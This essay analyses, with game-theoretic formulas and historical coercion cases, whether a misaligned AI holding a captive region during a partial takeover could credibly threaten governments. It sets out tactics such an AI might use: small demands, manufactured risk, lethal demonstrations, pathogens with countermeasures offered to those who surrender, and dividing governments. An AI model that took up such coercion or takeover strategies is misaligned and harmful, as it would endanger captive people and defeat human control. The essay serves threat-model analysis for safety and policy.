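# Credibility of a misaligned AI's threats and promises during a partial takeover

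## What a partial takeover is and what makes a threat believable

A partial takeover is a stage at which a misaligned AI holds territory, infrastructure or people by force while some governments can still act against it. "Misaligned" means that the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The people under its control are a captive population, whom the AI can harm at will or offer to keep safe in exchange for concessions from the governments outside. Whether those governments have reason to give in depends on whether they believe the AI would hurt the captives after a refusal and leave them alone after a concession. No AI has been in this position, so for now the analysis has to rely on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the study of coercion between states.

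### The situation

Suppose an AI has taken control of a coastal region with several million inhabitants. It runs the power and water, and its drones and armed robots keep the people in and foreign armies out. Other countries are intact and have working armed forces, and much of the hardware the AI runs on is in data centres on their soil. The AI threatens to cut off the region's water unless their governments leave the data centres running. In another version, it demands that they stand down the forces massed at the border.

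There is reason to expect an AI to demand that governments leave data centres running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an escaped AI needs to survive and operate: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. To contain the AI, governments have to target this infrastructure. Gruetzemacher proposes escalating measures against a hostile system, from isolating particular machines, through shutting down networks and denying the AI computing hardware, to switching off power and production and accepting catastrophic damage to society. A government that agrees to leave the data centres running gives up many of these measures.

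Researchers who write about loss of control have mostly considered other outcomes. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A partial takeover belongs with the cases where recovery is extremely costly but possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, have a similar category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that do great damage and are hard but still possible to contain. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted those 12 by outcome into seven categories, which include engineered pandemics, large-scale war and human extinction, but not coercion with hostages.

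The closest thing to a rehearsal for a partial takeover is an exercise at the research organisation RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, AI agents that nobody controls spread through the world's digital infrastructure and take over robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Many participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI on this scale might be nearly impossible. Their preferred responses differed widely, and were incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The scenario gave the agents no known motives. The players could have learned from a demand what the attacker wanted that day, but not what it would want afterwards.

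### Why bargaining needs a middle range of power

An AI makes demands only if it can't take what it wants. The philosopher Goldstein therefore limits *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) to AI systems with roughly human-level power. This limit follows from the model of war he uses, which goes back to the political scientist James Fearon.

In that model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot and gives each side a chance of winning the rest, while a deal destroys nothing. If the sides are equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is therefore better for both than war. The two expected shares add up to 0.8, and each side can use threats to try to get more of the remaining 0.2.

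If the AI is instead 99% likely to win a war that destroys only 1% of the pot, it expects about 0.98 from fighting, the governments expect about 0.01, and the room for a deal shrinks to 0.01. Goldstein compares this situation to people stepping on anthills. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero, and models of bargaining stop applying. An AI that strong does not need to ask anyone to leave the data centres running. A system much weaker than humans poses little risk, because people can stop it. Goldstein sees a wide range of systems between these extremes, including ones that can carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism and drone attacks but still face hard strategic questions about how to deal with humanity.

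Holding captives probably extends this range to weaker AIs. Kidnappers who could never defeat a police force still collect ransoms, because hurting someone doesn't require the power to win a war. An AI with poor military prospects can likewise bargain if it holds a region full of hostages. The AI may also be in this range only briefly, since its power may be growing. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on settlements with AIs that hold hard power, argues that when one actor approaches a decisive advantage, everyone else is under pressure to negotiate or threaten while they still can. Governments could feel that pressure as much as an AI could.

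### The threat and the promise

*The Art of Coercion*, by the political scientist Pauly (2025), divides coercion into three parts: a threatened punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target meets the demand. People tend to forget the assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes the standard example, from the economist Thomas Schelling. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop.

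In a partial takeover, the AI threatens that the captives will suffer if the governments refuse its demands. It also promises that if they comply, it will do no harm and make no further demands. This promise differs from a bribe because it offers the governments nothing they didn't have before the crisis.

A coercer bears the burden of a threat when it fails and of a promise when it succeeds (Slantchev 2014, *National Security Strategy*). If the governments give in, the AI never has to cut off the water, but it then has to leave the population alone even though it could keep using them to extract more. If they refuse, it has to back down or carry out the threat, which usually has drawbacks for the AI too. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, argues that this makes threats inherently implausible. It models coercion as a game in which the target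 resists or complies and the coercer punishes or accepts. Many later accounts end the game when the target concedes. Pauly objects that the coercer can still choose whether to do harm, and that the target knows this. The game therefore has four possible endings: refusal with harm, refusal without it, compliance with harm, and compliance without it.

The credibility of a threat or promise is the probability the government assigns to the AI doing what it said. It depends on the AI's ability and its willingness. Pauly illustrates ability with a mugger who can't credibly threaten to shoot because he has no gun, and willingness with a homeowner who might well shoot a trespasser on his own land but not on his neighbour's. An AI that runs a region's water supply can obviously turn it off, so doubts about its threat are mostly about willingness. That same ability makes its promise to leave the water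 on harder to believe, because it could still turn the water off the day after a concession. This is one reason a coercer has trouble making a threat and a promise credible together.

The kind of demand matters too. A demand to leave the data centres running requires governments not to act, which makes it deterrence, and the AI can make the threat once and wait. Slantchev points out that an opponent can get around deterrence with "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to set off the punishment. Governments might close one data centre for repairs, then a second. A demand to stand down their forces requires them to act. This is compellence, and the AI has to set a deadline or the governments can stall. Slantchev's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviets offered to explain their weapons movements "in due course" and the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson replied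 that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. Slantchev thinks this was a good line but bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the time to get their missiles working. In a hostage crisis, a deadline also leaves the governments little time to work out whom they are dealing with.

### The government's choice as a formula

According to Cebul and colleagues, a rational target considers how likely the challenger is to follow through if the target resists, and how likely it is to hold back if the target complies. Both can go into a simple calculation. Let H be the harm to the captive population and C the loss from making the concession, in the same units. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance of harm if it refuses, and r its estimate if it complies.

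A government that refuses expects to lose p × H. A government that complies expects to lose r × H, and it has also paid C. Complying is better when p × H is larger than r × H + C, or, rearranged, when

**(p − r) × H > C**

What counts is the gap between p and r, which is the amount by which a concession lowers the danger to the captives. The credibility of the threat alone doesn't settle anything. Take H = 100 and C = 20, so that the gap has to exceed 0.2:

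| Case | p | r | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, weak promise | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 80 + 20 = 100 | Refuse |
| Weaker threat, firm promise | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Comply |

In the top row, the government should refuse even though it is nearly sure that the AI will punish a refusal, because complying would reduce the risk only slightly. Making punishment certain (p = 1) would raise the gap to exactly 0.2, which would only make complying as good as refusing. The AI would gain more by getting r below 0.7. In the bottom row, the government should comply even though it thinks the AI is probably bluffing.

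These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured p or r for an AI of this kind, and the formula is simplified. It treats the harm as a single amount, assumes that governments decide by average outcomes, and ignores the possibility that they refuse on principle or give in out of pity.

C is easy to underestimate because it includes any lost chance of stopping the takeover as well as the immediate loss from the concession. Pauly notes that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it surrendered its border fortifications along with the territory. Goldstein similarly observes that when humans and an AI bargain over whether humans keep an off-switch, they are bargaining over who will be stronger afterwards.

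Suppose that standing down forces is itself a loss of 5 and lowers the chance of stopping the takeover by five percentage points, and that a complete takeover would be a loss of 300. The lower chance adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 300 = 15, so C is 20, as in the table. But 300 may be far too low, because a complete takeover would put everyone at the AI's mercy instead of one region. If the loss is 10,000, lowering the chance by just one percentage point adds an expected loss of 100, as much as the whole harm to the captives. C is then 105, and since p − r can never be more than 1, no combination of threat and promise could make complying worthwhile.

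The AI has some control over this, because it picks the demand. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes the coercer's dilemma, in which a larger demand gains more if it succeeds but raises the risk of war. Given the strong threat and weak promise in the table, a government should still grant a concession if C is below 10. An AI that understood this would ask for something small, or for something that looked small. A second demand would add to C if the government met it, or to r if the government refused and the captives suffered.

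So far the values of p and r have been given, but a government would have to estimate them, which is hard. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. By the formula, Bob should pay if he thinks that paying lowers the chance of losing everything by more than 0.1. But once he has refused, pressing the button would only make Alice $500 poorer. If Bob believes that she cares only about money and that nobody else will ever hear of the matter, he can put p close to zero.

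The estimate depends on the setting. Alice and Bob, as described, are in one-shot play, a single encounter with no later dealings. Repeated play is a series of encounters in which the players see and remember earlier conduct, so a player who breaks its word today may be worse off later. Cebul and colleagues describe a reputation for restraint as a kind of collateral in this sense, since a coercer that exploits one concession risks losing the next. If several governments survive, an AI that makes only one demand of each may still be in repeated play, because the others are watching.

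Those who expect such coercion to work and those who expect it to fail disagree on four points that affect their estimates of p and r. The first is whether the AI would punish a refusal once punishment could no longer change the answer, which bears on p. The second is whether it could bind itself beforehand, in a way that governments could check, to carry out its threat or keep its promise. The third is whether it would keep its word after getting what it asked for, and r depends mostly on this. The fourth is the effect of opacity, the government's inability to see what the AI ultimately wants, which could raise or lower either estimate.

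## The view that governments would believe the threats and give in

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman gives a detailed case for expecting governments to give in. In his scenario, AIs have secretly taken over the computers they run on. Nobody can stop them through software, but a government can still bomb the buildings, so they need a way to deter it. Shulman thinks biological weapons would suit them best, because these require no uranium mines or centrifuges and depend mostly on scientific skill. An AI with a pathogen that could kill most people would have roughly the standing of a nuclear superpower. It could then tell governments to leave it alone while it built robots and factories able to survive without humans. Shulman thinks this leverage would hold off many of the countermeasures governments might otherwise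 use, but would not complete a takeover.

Patel objected that governments would see that the AI wanted to take over, and that losing most of the population was surely better than losing all power to it. Shulman replied that leaders who refused would face certain death now, while those who gave in might catch up with the AI later or find that its promise of good treatment was true. This is a good reply if death really is certain after a refusal. But leaders who can't tell whether the promise is true may not be able to tell whether the threat is true either, and Shulman's answer applies the doubt only to the promise.

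His scenario also gives the AI more leverage than seizing one region would. The pathogen endangers nearly everyone, including the soldiers and engineers a government would need to fight back. If an AI held a population captive in one region, governments elsewhere could refuse its demands without losing their armed forces.

No government exercise has yet tested this view much. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, the rogue AI never communicated with the players, so they had no threats to believe or disbelieve. In all four runs the players looked for ways to attack it, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand its motives and psychology better. Their readiness to attack is weak evidence against the view, but they might have been more hesitant if the AI had threatened to destroy a specific city in return.

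### Large stakes and small differences

The simplest argument for this view is that as the possible harm H grows, a smaller gap between p and r is enough to make complying worthwhile. If the AI holds ten times as many people as in the earlier example, so that H is 1,000 and C is still 20, the gap only has to be just over 0.02.

Suppose that the government thinks the AI is very likely bluffing, with p = 0.10, and that complying would halve the danger, to r = 0.05. Refusing has an expected loss of 100. Complying has an expected loss of 70, made up of 50 from the remaining danger and 20 for the concession. The government should therefore give in, even though it expects the AI not to carry out the threat. Ellsberg wrote that a blackmailer has to make his threat "sufficiently plausible", and when the stakes are this high, a small probability that the AI will follow through is enough.

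Real leaders may be easier to frighten than the formula implies. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that leaders who invoke nuclear weapons exploit a horror of nuclear war that goes beyond any estimate of its probability multiplied by its consequences. People fear even getting close to it. A government watching millions of captives on television might feel a similar horror and concede without working out r.

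The calculation is flawed because it holds C at 20 while H grows. If a complete takeover is again a loss of 10,000, ten times H, and the concession lowers the chance of stopping the AI by one percentage point, C rises to 120. Complying then has an expected loss of 170, compared with 100 for refusing, so the government should refuse.

Whatever the size of H, if a complete takeover is ten times as bad as harm to the captives, every percentage point adds 0.1 to the gap the AI needs. Ten points put the necessary gap above 1, which is impossible. So an AI can't overcome this objection just by taking more hostages, unless their number approaches the number of people a complete takeover would endanger, as in Shulman's scenario, where the AI threatens most of humanity at once.

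The objection is weaker when a government has nearly lost. If its chance of stopping the AI is only 3%, no concession can lower that chance by more than three percentage points, a loss of 300 in these units. It should then comply if the gap is above 0.32. A government has the most reason to hold out when it has one last good chance. An AI that wanted concessions would try to make its victory look inevitable, because a government that thinks it has no chance has little to protect by refusing.

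A government that acts on very small probabilities can also be made to pay by people who can't carry out their threats. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter that threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless someone left money at a particular place. The letter soon turned out to be a hoax, as FAS's *A History of NEST* recounts. The harm to Boston would have been so large compared with the ransom that a gap between p and r of far less than one in a thousand would have justified paying. But anyone can write such a letter, and if the writer has no bomb, p and r are both zero. The United States responded by setting up a team that could search for nuclear material and assess later threats. A government threatened by an AI can similarly investigate whether p is 0.10 or zero, if the deadline allows.

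Governments find this difficult even with human opponents they have watched for decades. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. According to Perkovich, most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russian forces. But at least once, in the autumn of 2022, there was evidence that Russian military leaders were preparing for a possible nuclear detonation to stop Ukrainian advances. Treating all 135 threats as serious would have let Russia win concessions just by making threats, while dismissing them all would have meant missing the danger in autumn 2022. Under the large-stakes argument, governments would have to act on differences of a few percentage points, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate p and r that precisely for an AI.

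### Raising the risk without choosing the harm

A second argument is that the AI could make a kind of threat that doesn't require it to decide whether to punish a government that has refused. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The coercer starts or continues something that it can't fully control and that might cause a disaster, rather than saying that it will cause one. The danger lasts until the other side complies.

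In Schelling's best-known illustration, two climbers are roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because the jumper would die too. But one of them can move down to where the footing is worse, so that either might slip and drag the other over, although both are trying not to. If one climber can bear this risk longer, the other has a reason to give in, and neither has to decide to die. Schelling's brink is a slope like this, where nobody knows exactly how likely a fall is, rather than a sharp cliff edge where a person can stand safely and choose whether to leap.

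A vague threat doesn't have this effect. A coercer who says only that it *may* punish has admitted that it may not, and the target will guess that it would prefer not to. The danger has to be real and partly outside the coercer's control. In Schelling's example of two people in a rowing boat, saying "row, or I'll tip us both over" is unconvincing, but rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might capsize.

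Schelling mentions a 1% risk of disaster for every week without compliance. With H = 1,000, each week carries an expected loss of about 10, so two weeks of refusal carry about the same expected loss as conceding when C = 20. A government that expects the AI to maintain this risk for a month does better to concede at once, provided that conceding ends the danger. An uneventful week doesn't show that the AI is bluffing, since a real 1% risk leaves a 99% chance that nothing happens that week. The AI would want to keep the weekly risk low, because a high risk might kill the captives before the governments had time to respond.

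In a partial takeover, the AI might let the chlorine stocks at the region's waterworks run down, or send armed drones to patrol crowded streets near the border. Any clash with the governments' forces could then kill thousands without anyone ordering it. The AI could also let a machine it can't stop decide whether to carry out the threat, but it would have to prove that the machine exists.

The main weakness of this argument is that it needs an opponent who might lose control. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, find three sources of risk in nuclear crises: accidents, imperfect self-control, and imperfect control of other people. A humiliated or angry leader may do something ruinous, and subordinates may act without permission, as Soviet forces did when they shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba in 1962. Pauly and McDermott stress that after an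 accident somebody usually still has to choose to escalate, and that emotion makes this choice hard to predict. They are answering the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that if leaders remain rational and in control, nothing is left to chance.

Powell's point may apply better to an AI than to presidents. Governments have no good reason to assume that an AI gets angry, and an AI competent enough to seize a region and run its power grid will have trouble convincing anyone that it can't control its own drones. Accidents are still possible, especially with damaged equipment. An AI that relies on human allies, or consists of many agents that don't always agree, may also have imperfect control over them, and the governments' own soldiers can make mistakes. Still, the danger would be more believable from a clumsy AI than from a very capable one, although greater capability makes most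 threats more believable.

The climbers are roped together, so both would fall if one jumped, which is why a threat to jump isn't believable. An AI is not tied to its captives in the same way. If they die, it loses its bargaining chip and probably provokes an assault, but it may not care about the deaths themselves. If it doesn't, it could take risks that a human leader would find unbearable, and it might not need to leave the outcome to chance to make its threat believable.

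### An AI that does not mind killing

The third argument is that an AI indifferent to human lives may lose little by punishing people. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, one condition that favours extortion is a threat that hurts the victim much more than the threatener. An AI with robots might not face the horror at home and disobedience among soldiers that a human government would face if it starved a captured region.

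Retaliation may also deter an AI less. Shulman points out that developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so its goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. If a few hidden sites had the equipment to rebuild an industrial base, an AI could start a mutually destructive war and find the result acceptable. He adds that with today's technology such a site would have to be enormous. Until an AI has a much more compact site, it depends on supply chains and data centres that a war would wreck, so it too has reason to avoid one.

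Some AIs might kill people for practical reasons, whatever governments did. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of people alive would die if misaligned AIs took over, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. Many of these deaths would come from industrial expansion after the takeover. But he also expects deaths from the takeover itself, because strategies that kill large numbers of people may be more likely to succeed. He estimates that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, leaving aside cases where industrial expansion causes extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and they concern AIs that end up with effectively all power.

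He thinks a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of people, since it would find it harder to win otherwise. He also thinks an AI that has gained only part of the power might kill most people to keep it, because they would still be a threat. An AI that needs hostages to bargain with is by definition one of the weaker ones, so it's reasonable to take its threat seriously.

This supports a high p, but it may raise r just as much. Take p = 0.9 and r = 0.9, with H = 1,000 and C = 20. The expected loss is 900 from refusing and 920 from complying. If the AI is going to kill the captives anyway, refusing adds no danger, and conceding only makes the AI stronger. Someone who argues that governments should give in because the AI is a ruthless killer also needs a reason to think a concession would stop it.

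The AI might honour a deal in some circumstances. If it planned to kill the captives because it feared that an invading army would arm them, withdrawing the army would remove the motive. Greenblatt also suggests that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period. That would give the AI a reason to honour a deal, but it would also give the AI more to lose by killing captives after a refusal than is assumed in the argument from indifference. Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them in the middle of a fight. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive could be enough to protect them from industrial expansion, because an AI with cosmic ambitions would give up almost nothing by doing so. But he thinks such a motivation probably wouldn't reduce the killing much when killing helps the AI win.

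### What a demonstration can prove

An AI could make governments more likely to believe its threats by showing them what it can do. Patel suggested releasing an agent that harmlessly turns everybody blue. The AI might also cut off one town's water for a day in a captive region. Governments would then know that it had the ability to carry out its threats, which the writer of the Boston letter never showed.

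Governments would know less about the AI's intentions. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a credible threat to fight "requires projecting intentions" as well as having the military capability. Cutting off the town's water doesn't show that the AI would do the same to the whole region after a refusal, at much greater risk to itself, or that it would leave the water on after a concession. If the demonstration kills people, governments may raise r along with p, because they have just watched the AI harm captives before anyone had refused anything.

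Some demonstrations get no response from their audience. In 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich reports that the alert did not appear to affect either government.

An AI can show that its behaviour is conditional only if others see it treat those who comply differently from those who refuse. Shulman describes how an AI could do this on a mass scale, by releasing a pathogen that will kill people soon but not immediately and giving the countermeasure to those who surrender. Everyone can then see them live while others die. This is much stronger evidence than a blue face, because it bears on both p and r. Of the possibilities Shulman describes, this is probably the one that supports the view that governments would give in most strongly.

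Even when a government can test what an AI offers, the test covers only a short period. In a scenario from Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), an AI called U3 has released several pathogens, a fifth of the world's population is dead, and U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to any state that surrenders. The Russian government tests the samples, finds that they work, and accepts. U3's soldiers then fasten an explosive around the president's neck. The tests correctly showed that the vaccine worked, but they could not show how U3 would treat the government after it surrendered.

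*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells a bleaker story, in which the coercer is a robotics company instead of an AI. Under attack from governments, the company releases lethal pathogens and keeps a private vaccine, partly to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails and most humans die. Both stories are invented, and Clymer warns that the guesses in the first are probably wildly off, so neither is evidence of how often such offers would work. They do show that people who have thought about this kind of offer disagree about whether anyone would accept it.

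### Governments that yield one at a time

The discussion so far assumes that governments act together, but an AI could deal with each of them separately. In Clymer's story, Russia accepts an offer that the United States and China ignore.

The formula shows how this can happen even when everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose that all the captives are citizens of one country, with H = 1,000, and that conceding would lower the danger to them by 0.1, for a benefit of 100. Conceding also causes an immediate loss of 20 and lowers the chance of stopping the AI by two percentage points. If a complete takeover would be a loss of 10,000, the lower chance of stopping it adds 200. C for the world is then 220, which is more than the benefit, so the world as a whole should refuse. But if five countries would share the loss from a takeover equally, the country with the captives bears only 40 of the 200.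 Its own C is 60, which is less than 100, so a government that counts only its own losses will concede. After that, the other countries have a smaller chance of stopping the AI and less reason to hold out.

The AI can also offer more than safety. Shulman expects it to approach countries that are behind in AI or isolated, and to offer them technology in return for workers, robots and server farms. It could hand over some things whose benefits a government can check immediately, and say that another government will accept if this one declines. When Patel doubted that any state would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies, Shulman answered that a very skilled negotiator would have many arguments, and that all the other kinds of pressure would apply at the same time. In the formula, such gifts reduce C. If C falls below zero, a government may comply for the gifts even if it doesn't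 believe the threat at all, in which case the threat's credibility has little to do with its decision.

Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, where the Aztecs' local enemies made up most of the attacking forces. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. The comparison supports his claim that divided opponents can do much of a conqueror's work. Today's leaders could also read about the conquest and take it as a warning, which the Aztecs' neighbours didn't have.

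Governments are also divided internally. An AI that had hacked enough computer systems might know where a particular leader was and threaten to kill that person today. The leader's own p, H and C would then matter, and they might favour conceding even when the country's did not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests that an AI could persuade a dictator to further its goals by offering technological or political advantages. It also predicts that autocracies are more likely to take unwarranted risks because they lack certain checks and balances. A cabinet or parliament that has to approve a concession makes it harder for an AI to succeed by frightening or bribing one person.

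Other governments can try to stop a government from giving in. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, the players wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. Governments could use it to share the burden of holding out, for example by promising to help the country whose citizens are captive. They could also threaten to retaliate against any government that gives in. In Clymer's story, American and Chinese nuclear missiles hit Russian cities after Russia surrenders. Russia's C would have been far higher if it had expected this, although Shulman thinks an AI could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack.

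## The view that the threats would fail

An AI's coercion could fail because governments don't believe the threat, or because they believe the threat but not the promise. The two arguments assume different kinds of AI. The first assumes an AI that won't sacrifice anything to hurt people when it has nothing left to gain by it. The second assumes one that looks so dangerous that the captives seem doomed whatever the governments do.

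### Why the threat might be empty

Take the earlier numbers, in which harm to the captives is a loss of 100 for the government and a concession is a loss of 20. Suppose the concession is worth 20 to the AI, and harming the captives costs it 15 because it loses a bargaining chip and invites an assault. The government moves first and the AI moves second, so the game tree has four endings:

| Government | AI | Result for the government | Result for the AI |
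|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Harms the captives | −100 | −15 |
| Refuses | Spares them | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | Harms the captives | −120 | 5 |
| Complies | Spares them | −20 | 20 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. After a refusal, the AI gets −15 from harming the captives and 0 from sparing them, so it spares them. A government that can work this out expects 0 from refusing and −20 from complying, so it refuses. The AI gets nothing, although it could have carried out its threat at any time.

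By the same reasoning, the promise is completely believable. After a concession, the AI gets 20 from sparing the captives and only 5 from harming them, so p and r are both zero. Now suppose harming the captives makes the AI better off by 10 instead of worse off by 15, perhaps because guarding several million people ties up its robots. It will then harm them after either answer, so p and r are both 1, and the government should still refuse. The coercion can work on a government that knows all this only if harming the captives makes the AI better off after a refusal but not after a concession.

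That can happen. Suppose that if governments shut down the data centres abroad, the AI will need the region's electricity for its own computers, including the electricity that runs the water pumps. If that electricity is worth 25 to the AI, it gains 10 overall by taking it and letting the captives go thirsty. If the data centres stay on, it has no use for the extra electricity. Then p is 1, r is 0, and the government should comply. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, borrows the political scientist Kenneth Oye's term "explainer" for someone who points to an existing link between the other side's choice and the harm, whereas an extortionist creates that link. Governments could partly check such an explanation by estimating how much electricity the AI needs, which is easier than finding out what it ultimately wants.

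The empty-threat argument also depends on the AI having something to lose. Much of the 15 it would lose by harming the captives comes from the assault this would provoke, and if governments are going to attack anyway, harming the captives no longer adds that loss. Pauly describes a similar problem in criminal justice. Even if the death penalty deters a first murder, it doesn't deter a second, because the murderer already faces the worst punishment. Governments that want the AI to spare the captives after a refusal may therefore have to make a believable promise of their own.

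The AI may also lose little leverage by carrying out a threat. A kidnapper who kills his only hostage has nothing left to bargain with, but an AI with millions of captives could cut off the water to one suburb and still have the rest. It might also punish one government to convince others that its threats are real.

The argument's biggest weakness is that it requires the government to know the AI's payoffs. Suppose the government thinks there is a 25% chance that the AI would gain from punishing a refusal but not from punishing a concession, and that otherwise the AI has the payoffs in the table. Then p is 0.25 and r is zero, and that gap is large enough to make complying worthwhile. So the threat can work even if a rational AI probably wouldn't carry it out.

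### When complying doesn't bring safety

The second argument accepts that the AI would punish a refusal. It starts from Schelling's point, quoted by Pauly, that violence can only coerce if it is "avoidable by accommodation". Pauly's example is the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that he gets whipped for telling the truth, for lying, and sometimes for keeping quiet. Since he can't avoid being whipped, he says what he likes.

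Coercers sometimes want to keep punishing people even after getting what they wanted. Many scholars assumed that they would stop, as the AI does in the table above, because punishing people takes effort and resources. But in 1975 Cambodia seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and took its forty crew members hostage, and Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured their release. He wanted to warn anyone else who might take hostages.

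Pauly's own theory, from the article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and then the book, is that coercers face an "assurance dilemma". Making a threat more credible makes the promise not to carry it out if the target complies less credible. A coercer can show that it won't carry out a threat by destroying or locking away the means to do so, but then nobody fears the threat.

Suppose the AI starts with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, then puts explosives on every pumping station. This might raise p to 0.9. But the explosives will still be there after a concession, so r might also rise. If it rises to 0.6, the gap between p and r shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, and the government has less reason to comply even though the threat is more believable. With other numbers the gap could grow, so the dilemma doesn't mean that stronger threats always backfire.

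Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The simplest is that the coercer may be lying. It may have already decided to attack and be using the negotiations as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept sending diplomats to Washington after choosing war. It may also want to hurt the target once a concession has weakened it. Governments would have both worries about an AI that intended a complete takeover.

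Even an honest coercer can have trouble if it makes several demands. Suppose the AI wants the data centres left on and the armies withdrawn from the border, and threatens to cut off the water supply unless it gets both. A government willing to meet only the first demand would gain nothing by meeting it, since the AI could still cut off the water over the second. Pauly calls such demands entangled and recommends tying each one to its own punishment, so that a partial concession removes part of the danger.

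A coercer can also lose control of the punishment. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had the raid prepared to make the threat more credible. The city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives anyway. Allies can cause the same problem. When a British garrison surrendered to the French at Fort William Henry in 1757, France's Native American allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. An AI might communicate with its drones better than that commander did with his bombers, but any human allies or other AI agents it relied on might still turn off the water against its wishes.

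Lastly, a coercer may decide to punish a target after all because of what its concession reveals. A state that admits to a secret weapons programme, for example, shows its enemies that it was lying. Pauly's remedy is for the coercer to show what it already knows, so that conceding reveals little more. An AI that had broken into government networks might do this well. Governments that met its demand to leave the data centres running would also reveal little, except that threats can frighten them.

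### Four governments under pressure

Pauly tests the theory on attempts to stop states from getting nuclear weapons. He examines South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran in detail, using government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s, despite heavy pressure. Its leaders believed that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other countries were also punishing South Africa for apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed a broad sanctions law against apartheid. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, but Pauly attributes this to the white government's desire not to leave them to a Black-majority government.

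Iraq gave up more and still did not get its sanctions lifted. After the 1991 Gulf War it destroyed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in, but it disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. During the 1990s its leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose the latter.

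Libya agreed in 2003 to abandon its nuclear programme, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq. Although people often credit the invasion, Pauly finds that Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, demanded assurances when the threat became more frightening, first with the invasion and then with Saddam's capture. He suspected that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and attack anyway. They slowly won him over by keeping out officials who might spoil the deal and by sharing intelligence on the black-market network that had supplied him. Eight years later, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him.

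In 2018 North Korean state media described how the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force". Iran still signed a deal limiting its nuclear programme in 2015, when Qaddafi's fate was well known. The Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and had limited Congress's power to interfere with sanctions relief. Iran also waited until the danger of an independent Israeli attack had faded. In 2018 the Trump administration withdrew from the deal and reimposed the sanctions.

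These cases are good evidence that targets worry about the promise as well as the threat, but much weaker evidence that an AI's coercion would fail. Pauly counts 21 attempts to use threats against nuclear programmes, of which 15 (71%) led to some concession. In those attempts, the coercers were much stronger than their targets and wanted them to give up a means of defence. The figure is high partly because he counts temporary and partial concessions as successes. Still, Libya and Iran both accepted promises that were later broken. Pauly says that a promise doesn't have to be perfectly credible, because targets take bigger gambles to avoid worse punishments.

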